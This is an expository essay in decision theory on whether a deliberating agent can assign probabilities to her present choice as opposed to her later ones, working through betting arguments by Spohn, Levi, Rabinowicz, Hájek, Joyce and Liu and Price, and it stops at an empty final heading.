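# Why an agent that cannot predict its present choice can still predict its later ones

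## What the thesis says and what counts as an option

"Deliberation crowds out prediction" is the slogan of a thesis in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. According to the thesis, a person who is still deciding between courses of action should not assign probabilities to which one she will take. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for it in 1977. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, gave it the slogan and defended it from the late 1980s on. It has drawn a good deal of opposition, partly because people guess how they will behave all the time, and the thesis seems to rule this out.

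Suppose a woman has until this evening to accept or turn down a job, and is weighing the salary against the longer commute. She also estimates a 30 per cent chance that, if she takes the job, she will want to leave in two years' time and will resign, since she left her last two employers after about that long. Both questions are about her own conduct and are hers to decide, but she is deciding only the first today. The crowding-out thesis, as this report will call it, applies to her decision about the offer but not to her forecast about resigning.

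Her 30 per cent is a credence, a degree of belief that decision theorists write as a number between 0 and 1. Deliberation is the weighing that ends in a choice. An option is an act that she believes she can bring about by the choice she is now making. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, requires the agent to fully believe that she will carry out the act if she chooses it. Accepting the job meets this condition, since she only has to send an email, but being happy in the job does not. Resigning in two years also fails it, because whatever she resolves this evening, she will have to decide again when the time comes.

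"Prediction" has a wider sense here than in ordinary speech. Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that a person who gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning has not predicted a winner. The thesis also covers credences that fall short of ordinary predictions, such as an agent's equal credences that they will choose red or white wine at dinner. Hájek, who rejects the thesis, therefore prefers to call it "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC, and some later authors use that name.

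### Asking what to do and asking what one will do

The woman answers her two questions on different grounds. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, illustrates the difference with a player before a match. The player may predict that she will lose, because her opponent is stronger. Or she may decide to throw the match, perhaps to save her strength. Either way she expects to lose, but the prediction rests on evidence that a loss is likely, while the decision rests on what counts in favour of losing. Anyone can ask whether she or some other player will lose, but only she can ask whether to lose.

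Evidence about what an agent will do, however good, does not replace the agent's decision to do it. Hieronymi imagines a volunteer in whom neuroscientists have implanted a chip that controls his thoughts. They tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them, so he predicts the walk. To go for that walk intentionally, he still has to decide to go, and in deciding he will consider reasons for walking, which do not include the scientists' track record.

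In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) put both questions into one conversation at a bed-and-breakfast. The owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question but leaves the toast on the plate, she can add it to his bill. If he says yes to the second but then orders none, she can grumble, especially if he does it all week, but she can't charge him, because he only told her what he expected. To charge him, she would have to change the house rules and take orders a day ahead.

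### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The thesis has a weak and a strong version, and Rabinowicz gave them a standard wording in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a credence of 0 or 1, so the woman cannot be certain either that she will accept or that she won't. On the strong thesis, she gives her options no credences at all, which rules out a credence of 70 per cent as well as certainty.

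Levi accepts the strong thesis in much this form but thinks Rabinowicz's weak thesis is not weak enough. In his own version, every option must remain a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing the agent fully believes excludes it. An option can meet this condition even if its probability is 0. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it never settles there remains possible. Likewise, an agent with infinitely many equally probable options would have to give each of them probability 0 while treating each as open, and Levi's weak thesis allows this. It does not allow her to fully believe that she will take a particular option, or that she won't. For a yes-or-no choice about a job, the two versions are nearly equivalent.

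Levi also allows the woman to be certain that she will take one of her options. Suppose she can accept, decline, or ask for another week, and is sure she will do exactly one of these. Eight propositions then describe what she might choose, including combinations such as "accept or ask for another week" and the two trivial cases, "one of the three" and "none of the three". On Levi's strong thesis, she assigns probability 1 to the first trivial case and 0 to the second, but assigns no probability to the other six propositions.

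The thesis is about what a deliberating agent should do. Levi thinks she should not assign credences to her own options, for reasons to do with betting and the role of probabilities in choice. He does not claim that having such credences is impossible or self-contradictory. Rabinowicz mentions an even milder reading, on which the woman might keep a forecast of tonight's answer as an observer of herself but ignore it when deciding.

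The strong thesis rules out only unconditional probabilities. It allows conditional ones, which are probabilities of one thing on the supposition of another. She could hardly decide about a job without some of these, such as how likely she is to get on with the new team if she accepts, or how likely a better offer is if she declines. Her forecast about resigning is also conditional. The probability is 30 per cent if she accepts and 0 if she declines, since she can't resign from a job she never took. A conditional prediction is the probability of a later choice on the supposition that she takes a certain option now.

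What she may not have is a single overall figure for resigning. Rabinowicz, following Spohn and Levi, shows why. By the rules of probability,

P(accept) = [P(resign) − P(resign | decline)] ÷ [P(resign | accept) − P(resign | decline)]

where the upright bar means "given that". If she put the overall chance of resigning from this job at 12 per cent, it would follow that her credence in accepting tonight is 0.12 ÷ 0.30, or 40 per cent. So the strong thesis extends beyond the options themselves to every event whose probability depends on which of them she takes.

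### How one choice changes its status

Something is an option only relative to a particular decision problem. The statistician Leonard Savage divided decision problems into acts, states of the world that the agent's choice does not affect, and the consequences that acts and states together produce. In his scheme, states have unconditional probabilities and acts do not. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later saw no need for three kinds of entity, so he treated all three as propositions and gave every one of them a probability. Levi replies that Savage's division was already a division among propositions. It fixes which propositions receive a probability in a given problem, so the same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another.

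A woman is deciding this evening whether to accept a job. For her, "she accepts the job" is an act. For her flatmate, who is deciding whether to look for a new tenant, it is a state of the world, and the flatmate can easily assign it a probability. Next spring, when the woman decides whether the commute justifies buying a car, it will be a settled state for her too.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes the same change within one agent's life. When someone makes a series of decisions, the choice of an option can pass "from consequence to act to part of the state of the world", and her probabilities change at each step. Tonight the resignation is one possible consequence of accepting. In two years, when she decides whether to resign, it will be an act. A month after that, it will be part of the background to some other decision, such as where to live. Skyrms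 counts this in favor of Jeffrey's system, in which an act has a probability like any other proposition. He and Levi agree that a choice changes its status over time, but they disagree about whether it should lose its probability while it is an act.

The crowding-out thesis covers a choice only at the stage when it counts as an act, so it applies only to the present choice, the one that the current deliberation will settle. Until the agent starts deliberating about a later choice, it may forecast that choice much as it would forecast someone else's. Levi states this limit outright, and Spohn came to accept it. People who misread the thesis overlook this limit and think the thesis forbids an agent from assigning a probability to anything it will do.

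### Discussions that run the two together

The thesis is easy to misread when it is worded loosely. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, begins with the view that a deliberating person should ignore evidence about "what you are likely to do". Those words cover what she is likely to do next year as well as tonight. Vavova's next sentence narrows the claim to credences about one's options, but a reader who stopped at the first would take the thesis to be much broader. The wording in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) is safer. The question there is whether someone can treat an action as a live option for her and also assign a probability to her doing it. The post goes on to a separate claim, that an agent's freedom can limit what anybody can predict about her, even with full information.

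White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, discusses a related moral worry about people who plan around their own expected bad behaviour. They seem to treat their future choices "as though they were merely features of" their situation, and so to dodge responsibility for them. This worry is about how people use forecasts of their later choices, so one could share it and still think the crowding-out thesis false.

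Hieronymi's draft contains a more interesting case of treating predictions of present and later choices together. Her target is the idea that someone who is certain about a piece of her future cannot sensibly make a decision about it. She argues against it with what she calls happy cases, where people are sure they will do what they also want themselves to do. One person is certain that she will take the job. Another is certain that her resolve will hold once she has become a whistle-blower or adopted a child, and this helps her decide to go ahead. Hieronymi presents both as counterexamples, but the first certainty concerns the choice the person is now making, while the second concerns later choices, which Levi never said an agent could not predict. Hieronymi anticipates this reply: the person is sure that she will stay firm if she chooses this course today, but not yet sure that she will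 choose it. She then turns to cases that bear on a present choice, such as a woman who is still undecided about adopting a child but trusts her best friend's word that she will, and her argument does not depend on combining the two kinds of certainty.

Writing on artificial agents tends to include all of an agent's own actions in the probabilistic model or leave them all out. In control engineering and reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the agent "is never included into the probabilistic model", according to *Shaking the foundations* (2021); the model covers only the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that "predict both future perceptual inputs and their own actions", mainly so that similar agents can foresee one another's behaviour. As the paper introduces the idea, "their own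 actions" includes both the move an agent is about to make and all its later moves. On the crowding-out thesis, these need different treatment, and an agent could leave its present move without a probability while still forecasting the later ones.

A forum post on language models, *a case for llms as self predictors*, goes further and defines actions as a subset of the beliefs that become more likely because the agent holds them. Its example is picking up a glass of water: "whenever I believe that I will grab the glass, I actually will". On this definition, forecasting the act and choosing it are one event. This is somewhat plausible for a glass within reach, but much less so for an Olympic medal, which the post also discusses, because a medal depends on years of further choices about training and diet. The post acknowledges that its account of goals does not yet cover such long-term aims.

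In the medal and resignation examples, the choices are years apart and clearly distinct, but the gap can be much smaller. In Hieronymi's second story about neuroscientists, a man pays them to make sure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. The evening before, that decision is clearly a later one. Shortly before 7:30, he looks at the weather and decides to stay on the couch, still confident that he will change his mind at 7:30. He has made one choice and is predicting another that is perhaps ten minutes away. The bed-and-breakfast example shows that a delay before acting is not enough to make a choice a later one. If the owner took orders a day ahead, the guest would decide today about tomorrow's toast, even though the guest would still eat it tomorrow. A choice seems to count as later when a fresh deliberation will settle it, however long or short the wait. This leaves open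 what makes a deliberation fresh, and how close together two deliberations can be before they amount to a single choice.

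## A bet on the choice one is making now

Decision theorists usually measure a person's credence by offering them a bet. Suppose a ticket pays 200 euros if it rains tomorrow, and a man is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90 euros. His betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, and on the standard view this is also his credence in rain. If the sums are small and he cares only about the expected payout, the rate doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so his price for a 20-euro ticket would be 9 euros. Spohn's and Levi's arguments for the crowding-out thesis start from the case where the ticket is on a choice that its buyer is still making.

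### When the rate stops mattering

A diner is choosing between red and white wine, and red is worth 4 euros more to her. A friend offers her a ticket that costs 10 euros and pays 15 if she orders white. If she buys it and orders white, she makes 5 euros on the bet and gives up 4 euros' worth of enjoyment, so she ends up 1 euro better off than if she had ordered red and not bet. If the ticket instead cost 4 euros and paid 6, ordering white would earn her only 2 euros, which doesn't make up for missing the red, so she would turn the ticket down.

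Both tickets cost two thirds of their prize. If they had been bets on rain, she would have bought both with a credence in rain above two thirds, and neither with a credence below it. Because they are bets on her own order, she buys one and refuses the other. She should even buy a ticket that costs 95 euros and pays 100, although she thought the event unlikely, because it also earns her 5 euros if she orders white.

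The figures of 10 and 15, and 4 and 6, come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of an argument in Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Spohn argued that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends only on the gain. If betting rates reveal credences, and the agent has no betting rate for an act, then a model of her decision should contain no credence for it. By an act he meant something that the model treats as fully under the agent's control. Walking across town can be an act in a model that ignores possible hindrances, but not in one that follows each step of the walk, since the agent might then have a probability for arriving that depends on how the steps go. Ledwig's *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) argued that Spohn's principle is best read as covering acts that the agent can perform now.

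Rabinowicz objects that the diner buys the large ticket only because she is sure that she would then order white. Her control over the order doesn't guarantee that, because betting and ordering are separate decisions. She must also be certain that she will act rationally once she holds the ticket. But if she is certain of that and can work out which choice is rational, she is certain what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out. On this reading, Spohn's argument for the strong thesis relies on an assumption that conflicts with the weak one.

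The argument can be repaired by assuming only that the diner thinks she would *probably* order white if she held the large ticket. Before her friend speaks, she gives white a low credence. The offer raises it, because she now expects to buy the ticket and order white. A betting rate is therefore unsuitable here, since it should measure the credence she had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts that this rules out betting rates for present options, though he notes that the same reasoning seems to count against bets on later choices too.

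### Choosing and betting at once

Levi reaches the same result by treating the wine and the bet as one decision. This time the friend offers the diner a ticket that pays 10 euros if she orders red, the wine she prefers. She has four options, since she can order either wine with or without the ticket. If white without the ticket is worth 0 and red without it is worth 4, the options have the following values at three ticket prices:

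| Option | Ticket costs 9 | Ticket costs 10 | Ticket costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with the ticket | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Red, without the ticket | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| White, with the ticket | −9 | −10 | −11 |
| White, without the ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 9 euros she should buy the ticket and order red. At 10 she breaks even if she does this, and at 11 she should not buy it. The most she will pay is 10 euros, the whole prize, so her betting rate for red is 10 ÷ 10, or 1.

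If her betting rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will order red. Levi takes this to be full belief, since her top price is exactly 10 euros. But on the weak thesis, an option has to remain a serious possibility for the agent, and white no longer is one, so red is her only option. Adding a rosé that she likes exactly as much as the red doesn't make white an option again, because she would pay the full 10 euros for a ticket on "red or rosé".

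In every decision, an option that the agent's standards of rational choice would reject would stop being an option before she could apply them, so the admissible options would always be the same as the available ones. A rule such as "choose the option with the highest expected value" would then never exclude anything. Levi thinks people use such rules to police themselves, which makes sense only if the rules sometimes exclude things they could have done. He therefore keeps the rules and gives up credences about the choice one is making now.

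Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi has priced the ticket only in combination with an order of red. He gives the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, and also willing to swerve without accelerating. If she doubts that she will swerve, she had better not accelerate. The diner may likewise be happy to order red and buy the ticket, yet refuse to pay 10 euros for the ticket considered on its own, because she isn't sure she will order red. Levi answers that, by hypothesis, she can choose the combination, and if she does, she cannot doubt that she will order red. To consider the ticket on its own, she would have to stop treating the wine as something she is deciding. Levi accepts that she can then have a credence about what she will order, because she is no longer deliberating about it.

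They also disagree about ties. Rabinowicz points out that if the diner likes red and rosé equally, Levi's method gives each a rate of 1, so her credences in the two would add up to 2. Levi replies that no rational person would pay the full prize for both tickets, and that a tie fixes a rate only for "red or rosé". But if the friend offered only the ticket on red, she could pay the full 10 euros, order red and lose nothing, and the same goes for a ticket on rosé alone. A rate obtained in this way looks like a poor measure of belief. Levi himself says that a deliberating agent's betting rate for an option, if she has one, doesn't reveal how probable she thinks the option is. Rabinowicz agrees, but they differ over whether she should have a credence anyway.

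Hájek also objects that a rational person needn't be certain that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when she chooses. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which option is the rational one, and deliberation is largely for finding out. An agent who saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about, so Hájek suggests renaming the thesis "rationality crowds out deliberation". This last objection seems to be his strongest. The diner pays the full prize for the ticket on red because she already knows that she prefers red, and someone still weighing the two wines would not pay that much.

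Hájek also objects to Levi's use of "available". A diner who is certain that she will order red is still *able* to order white, and she can still judge by her standards that white would be worse. Levi needs a narrower sense, in which an option stops being available once the agent fully believes that she won't take it. A reader who rejects that sense can accept the betting rate of 1 without concluding that the rules of choice have no use.

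### How far belief depends on betting

All these arguments rely on a close tie between credences and bets. The tie is closest in the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) set out to measure degrees of belief. Ramsey took a degree of belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. He thought of ordinary life as a series of gambles, in which going to the station, for example, is a bet that the train will run.

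Suppose a traveller values the trip at 10 if the train runs and at −5 if it doesn't, and values staying at home at 0. If her credence that the train will run is *p*, then going is worth

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

and she should go only if *p* is above one third. Other gambles on the train, with other stakes, would narrow the figure down. Ramsey's result was that if a person's preferences among such gambles are consistent in certain ways, they fix both her credences and the values she puts on outcomes, apart from the choice of scale. In this model, to have a credence is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others.

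In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) ask what the model would need to include a credence that she will go to the station. It would need a second gamble, on her going. Suppose she is offered this gamble while she is deciding, and she wins 3 if she goes and loses 1 if she stays. Going is worth 15*p* − 2 if she accepts the gamble and 15*p* − 5 if she refuses it, while staying is worth −1 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. She should accept the gamble and go if *p* is above two fifteenths, and otherwise refuse it and stay. The offer makes going more attractive, but none of the four values includes a probability that she will go, and her choice still depends on how likely she thinks the train is.

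Liu and Price compare Ramsey's agent to someone who can freely set a bank of toggle switches, one for each gamble. An observer works out her credences from how she sets them. Until she sets the switches, the model doesn't specify her beliefs, and afterwards there is nothing left to be uncertain about. In a 1929 essay, Ramsey wrote that we can have a degree of belief about what will follow if we do something without having one about whether we will do it. He described the question of whether we will do it as "not being an intellectual problem", since we can make it true or false ourselves. In a footnote, he exempted future voluntary actions from this claim.

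So the strong thesis holds within Ramsey's model, at least for present choices. Rabinowicz concludes that the model ties belief too closely to betting. He notes that even an offer to bet on rain can change the credence it should measure, because the buyer may suspect that the seller knows something. Theorists remove this influence by imagining a bookmaker with no private information. They can't remove it so easily when the bet is on the bettor's own choice, but Rabinowicz sees no reason to infer that the bettor lacks the belief. Joyce, a decision theorist who has long argued with Levi on this subject, agrees. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says that the difficulty shows only that such probabilities are hard to measure.

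Rabinowicz describes a way to measure an agent's credence about the choice she is making now. The diner agrees to trade a ticket that pays 10 euros if she orders red, without knowing whether her friend will make her buy it or sell it. Suppose her credence that she will order red is 0.7. At a price of 7 euros, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At 6 euros, buying is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 and selling is worth −1. If she has no idea which side she will be on and judges the deal by the worse of the two expected values, she will accept only at 7 euros. Dividing that price by the prize gives her credence. Since she doesn't know whether ordering red will win or lose her money, the deal gives her no extra reason to order it.

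Rabinowicz admits that the method is fragile. Once she suspects that her friend will make her buy, she has a motive to order red, and her credence changes. The method also depends on that cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under Levi's own rule, which takes account of the worst possible outcome, she would refuse even at 7 euros. Still, the example shows that a credence in a present option could, in principle, affect a choice without becoming a motive for the option. For someone who follows Ramsey in defining credence by ordinary gambles, this changes the definition.

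### What the credence would be for

Spohn had a simpler argument as well, and he told Rabinowicz that it is what makes the strong thesis so intuitive. To find the expected value of an option, the agent takes each outcome it might have, multiplies the value of that outcome by its probability given the option, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) × V(outcome)

To decide what to order, the diner might use her chance of a headache if she orders red and her chance of one if she orders white. She doesn't use the chance that she will order red. She chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", and nobody could work out that probability from her choices or preferences. Spohn concludes that there is no reason to include it in a model of her decision.

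By 2007, Levi was defending his own thesis in much the same terms. He grants that probabilities for one's own options can be coherent, but denies that a deliberating agent could use them. This position is a good deal weaker than "deliberation crowds out prediction" suggests. If the probabilities entered into her expected values, they would serve as betting rates, and the argument that the rules of choice exclude nothing would apply again. If they didn't, they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect on her deliberation.

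Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is a poor reason for giving up a belief. Suppose the diner had good evidence this morning that she would order red tonight, and put the chance at 70 per cent. Opening the wine list gives her no evidence against that figure, so he sees no reason for her to abandon it unless keeping it would do some harm. He also thinks it could be useful, because it could help her decide which options to consider seriously. If the list includes a cider that doesn't look appealing, and she thinks she is very unlikely to order it, she can give it little thought. He adds that shifting credences may help explain why some deliberations fail to settle.

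Spohn answered privately that this objection mistakes decision theory for a theory of how people deliberate, and that he knew of no adequate theory of deliberation. This answer lets him keep the formula, but it narrows his principle to a claim about what decision models should contain. A defender of the thesis could instead say that before the diner starts on the wine list, she is deciding which drinks to think about. Her order is still a later choice at that point, so the thesis allows her to forecast it. This reply works less well if she consults the forecast halfway through, while she is still considering the cider.

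Joyce gives these credences a larger role. He distinguishes an act from the decision to perform it, and holds that an agent who sees an act as under her control must believe that deciding on it will bring it about. Her beliefs about her own decisions are unusual because, under the right conditions, they are self-fulfilling. If she becomes sure that she has decided on red, that belief helps make it true. Joyce follows the philosopher David Velleman, who calls this "epistemic freedom". An agent may believe she has decided on whichever of two options she likes, since believing it will supply the evidence for it.

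As Liu and Price describe Joyce's account, deliberation is a gradual change in the agent's beliefs about what she will decide. If a diner finds two wines equally attractive, she is equally confident of deciding on each. When she remembers that she is having fish, white begins to look better, and she grows more confident that she will decide on white. Once she is certain, she has decided. Letting beliefs follow preferences in this way would ordinarily be wishful thinking, but Joyce argues that it isn't here, because the beliefs produce their own support as they strengthen. He concludes that deliberation "mandates" prediction.

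Joyce nevertheless agrees with Spohn that the probability of an act has no place in calculating its value. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to order white, so I should". He even calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory", which is almost Levi's phrase. Joyce uses them to explain what causes an action, while Levi and Spohn ask what an agent needs to judge which action is best. An agent could need act probabilities for the first purpose but not for the second.

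### Credences that vanish and return

Hájek objects to the whole thesis. People are uncertain what they will do while they deliberate, and since probability is our best theory of uncertainty, he expects it to apply here too. He imagines someone taking a long time to choose between jobs at two universities. One dean suddenly raises the salary by $10,000. It seems natural to say that the candidate has become more likely to take that job, even though the deliberation isn't over, but the strong thesis doesn't allow this.

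A person who has no credence about the choice she is making also has no overall credence about anything that depends on it, such as whether she will resign from a job she has not yet accepted. If Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no credence that she will worry. A person may also have a credence all day about which wine she will order tonight, lose it when she opens the list, and regain it when she orders. Neither change follows the standard rule for revising credences, on which a person's new credences are her old ones conditional on what she has learned.

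In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Their detective, Marple, was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she is 75 per cent confident would be misleading his superiors, and there is no newer figure to report. Any real thinker takes time to revise a belief, and has such a gap in the meantime. The comparison explains why a credence might be missing for a while, but not why deciding on a wine should set one aside, since Marple has new evidence and the diner may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge the difference and look elsewhere for the explanation.

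The salary example is harder to answer, since people do talk like that in the middle of long decisions. But nobody deliberates for weeks without a break. Between periods of weighing the offers, the candidate may wonder, much as a friend would, which job she will end up taking. Rabinowicz mentions a milder reading that would permit this, since it lets her keep an observer's forecast. Hájek objects to such a view because a person can have a credence without attending to it, so taking up the agent's role need not remove it.

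Vavova thinks that Hájek's wine example is too easy. She borrows a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a woman who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon. In a second case, the woman trains reliably, but entry is by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the woman herself should see them differently, because she controls whether she sticks to the training but not whether she wins the lottery. If she bets against herself as readily in the first case as in the second, she treats something under her control as a matter of luck, and may bring about her own failure.

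Vavova doesn't claim that the woman has no credence. She says a smoker who wants to quit ought to know how often smokers fail, so that he can arrange support and avoid starting in a stressful month. She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction, but leaves open how to put this formally. She suggests, for instance, that the woman might be less confident of failure than the statistics indicate, or might treat the statistics as weaker evidence when the outcome is up to her.

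These are good cases, but they are mostly about later choices. The woman decides today whether to sign up and start training, but she will have to decide in February whether to get out of bed and run on a wet morning. Her 30 per cent is the probability that she will keep going if she resolves to run, and neither Levi nor Spohn in his later work objects to a conditional prediction like that. Finishing the marathon doesn't meet Levi's condition for an option either, since she can't be certain of running it merely because she chooses to today. Vavova sets the choice of wine aside as too easy to be troubling, yet the thesis applies most directly to that kind of case. Her answer to Hájek is therefore better evidence that self-prediction is awkward when a plan is hard to carry out than that it is awkward to have credences in present options.

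### "Will I?" and "Shall I?"

Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge for the missing explanation. If you ask a man whether he believed yesterday that it would rain, he searches his memory for evidence of what he believed. If you ask whether he believes it is raining now, he looks out of the window, because he can answer the question about his belief by settling the question about the weather. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because he looks through the question about himself to the weather.

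Moran extends the point to action. A person who wonders "Will I order the red?" while she is free to order it or not will normally answer by settling "Shall I order the red?", which means thinking about the fish, the price and the headache. Once she has decided, she knows what she will do, and she knows it from making the decision rather than from studying her habits. Liu and Price argue that the crowding-out thesis, properly understood, is this point applied to action. While she is deciding, deliberation displaces evidence as her way of knowing what she will do.

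Liu and Price illustrate this by continuing the story of the bed-and-breakfast. The guest has spent a week predicting that he will order toast the next day, and has been wrong every time. The exasperated owner now asks whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he *expects* to order toast this morning. The second question could be hard to answer for practical reasons. He may be unable to think about two things at once so early in the day, or his expectation may be changing too fast to report. They think transparency is a stronger reason. While he is still undecided about the toast, asking what he expects to order amounts to asking the first question again, and he can answer only by deciding.

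They think the same grounds explain the fallacy that Joyce identified. While the diner is still deliberating, her credence that she will order white has to come from her reasons for ordering white, so it can't be one of those reasons. They do allow some similar reasoning. Someone who remembers predicting this morning that she would order white might order it to prove herself right. Her reason is then a fact about what she believed earlier, which is evidence like any other.

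Hájek would say that the guest at the bed-and-breakfast has plenty of evidence about this morning's toast, more than the owner has, because he can also feel which way he is leaning. Liu and Price don't deny that this evidence exists. They imagine that the guest carries a phone whose digital assistant, Siri, keeps up-to-date probabilities for his possible acts, based on his purchases, restaurant bookings and Facebook "likes". While he hesitates, Siri might put the chance of toast at 15 per cent. In Ramsey's model, the guest himself has no such credence. A combined model uses the guest's own credences where he has them and Siri's elsewhere, so it includes a credence for every option.

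Whether this refutes the thesis depends on what counts as the agent. If the guest and his phone together make up one extended agent, that agent has a credence about a choice it is still making. Liu and Price expect Moran to deny that they do, because Siri takes no responsibility for what the guest decides. On this view, Siri is no more a part of the guest than the owner is, even though Siri is in his pocket and the owner is across the room. Liu and Price sympathise with this answer but don't think anyone has to accept it. The thesis is true of some systems but not others, so anyone who asks whether it is true of "agents" should first say which systems the word covers.

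Liu and Price diagnose Joyce's dispute with Levi in the same way. For Ramsey, a belief should fit the evidence, and an intention is a different kind of state. The diner forms the intention to order red and then believes that she will because she intends to. Joyce treats the self-fulfilling belief as part of the intention. Ramsey and Joyce both hold that her earlier evidence about her habits doesn't settle what she should believe about her order while she is deciding, and Joyce writes that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore" such evidence. When Levi denies that she can predict her choice, he means a prediction based on ordinary evidence, and Liu and Price argue that Joyce agrees with him about that.

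The diagnosis fits Joyce well but Hájek less well. Hájek thinks that ordinary evidence, such as a person's past choices, can support a credence about her present option while she is still considering it, and agreeing on what "belief" means would not remove that difference. Not everyone accepts Liu and Price's suggestion that little is at stake. Levi points to a 1987 result by the game theorist Robert Aumann about correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which players may act on a common signal and none would gain by ignoring it. Aumann assumed that the players start from shared probabilities for every combination of their actions, so each player has probabilities for her own actions. Rabinowicz doubts that the strong thesis would do much damage to game theory in general, but he did not know whether results of this kind could hold without that assumption.

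## A bet on a choice one will make later

On Monday, a man wonders whether he will go for a run on Saturday morning. He won't decide until he wakes up that day and sees the weather, so the run is a later choice, which the crowding-out thesis seems to allow him to predict. He has run on about one Saturday in five this year, so he puts the chance at 0.2. If bets reveal credences, as Spohn's and Levi's arguments assume, the price he would pay for a ticket on the run should reveal this figure, much as the price he would pay for a ticket on rain reveals his credence in rain.

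### What the ticket does to the run

A friend offers him a ticket that pays 100 euros if he runs on Saturday. Holding it would give him a good reason to get up, and he thinks he would then run with a probability of 0.8. If he considers only the money, the ticket is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros to him, and he would buy it at any lower price. Suppose the friend wants to buy such a ticket from him instead. He would then owe 100 euros if he ran, so he puts the chance of running at 0.05 and would sell for anything above 5 euros.

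Rabinowicz assumes that a person's highest buying price and lowest selling price coincide, but here they are 75 euros apart. Buying and selling look equally good to the man at 42.50 euros, but the resulting betting rate of 0.425 doesn't match his credence in a run with the ticket, without it, or after selling it.

The diner's bet on her own order had the same fault, because the offer changed the credence it was meant to measure. According to the repaired version of Spohn's argument, she had no credence in her order. Rabinowicz objects that this argument "proves too much". By the same reasoning, the man has no credence in Saturday's run, and nobody has a credence in any later act that a large enough prize would make attractive. The argument needs only an imaginary offer, so it would rule out these forecasts even when nobody offers a bet.

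The objection has less force against Levi's version. He priced the diner's ticket together with her order because she could choose both at once. On Monday, the man can only buy the ticket or refuse it, since he can't yet choose to run on Saturday, so nothing raises his betting rate to 1. Levi says that someone who expects to do one of two acts, but is not deciding between them, should value a bet on an act by how likely she thinks it is, whichever act she prefers. This leaves out how the ticket may change her motives before she acts, so it doesn't give a price that would reveal the man's 0.2.

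### From the run to the ticket

Rabinowicz also states the objection in terms of probabilities. Suppose the friend really has offered to sell the ticket, and the man is deciding whether to buy it. Let B stand for buying the ticket and R for running on Saturday. He will either buy or not, so the overall chance of a run is the average of the chances in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

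P(R) = P(R | B) × P(B) + P(R | not B) × (1 − P(B))

Solving this for P(B) gives the formula used earlier to calculate the woman's credence in accepting the job from her chance of resigning. The man puts the chance of a run at 0.8 if he buys and 0.2 if he doesn't. If he also puts the overall chance at 0.35, then P(B) = (0.35 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25. He therefore gives himself a 25 per cent chance of buying the ticket while still deciding whether to buy it, which the strong thesis rules out. To be consistent with the thesis, he has to drop the 0.35, but he can keep the 0.8 and the 0.2 as conditional predictions.

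Any event can take the place of the run if its probability differs between buying and not buying the ticket. If the probability is the same, the formula divides by zero and gives no probability for buying. Spohn made the general point in 1977 that a decision model that gives an event an unconditional probability assumes that the agent takes it to be independent of her acts. The man can therefore have an overall probability for rain on Saturday. He can also have one for voting in next year's election, a later choice that the ticket doesn't affect.

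The man doesn't need an overall figure for later choices that depend on his present one. If the ticket costs 40 euros, buying it is worth 80 − 40 = 40 euros to him. Had he used the 0.35, he would have valued it at 35 − 40 = −5 euros and turned down a good offer. He knows that the overall figure, if he had one, would lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A ticket that paid only 1 euro might raise the chance of a run from 0.2 to 0.21. Under the thesis, he still couldn't have an exact overall figure, but he would know it to within one percentage point.

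He has to be careful about which conditional probabilities he keeps. Suppose he thinks that, if he runs on Saturday, the chance that he bought the ticket is 4 in 7, or odds of 4 to 3. Since buying makes a run four times as likely, the odds before taking the run into account must be 1 to 3, and his probability of buying is again 0.25. Rabinowicz points out that probabilities of consequences given acts, together with probabilities of acts given consequences, can fix the probabilities of the acts. An agent who accepts the strong thesis can do without the second kind, because expected values use only the first.

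None of this affects the man's forecast when he isn't deciding about a ticket. Rabinowicz notes that a person may have no present choice to make, or none that affects the later act. The formula then gives no reason to withhold an overall probability. The betting argument still does, because it defines a credence by how the man would respond if offered a bet, and the offer would change his motives. Anyone who accepts that definition therefore needs a bet that doesn't change the man's motives.

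### A bet that he forgets

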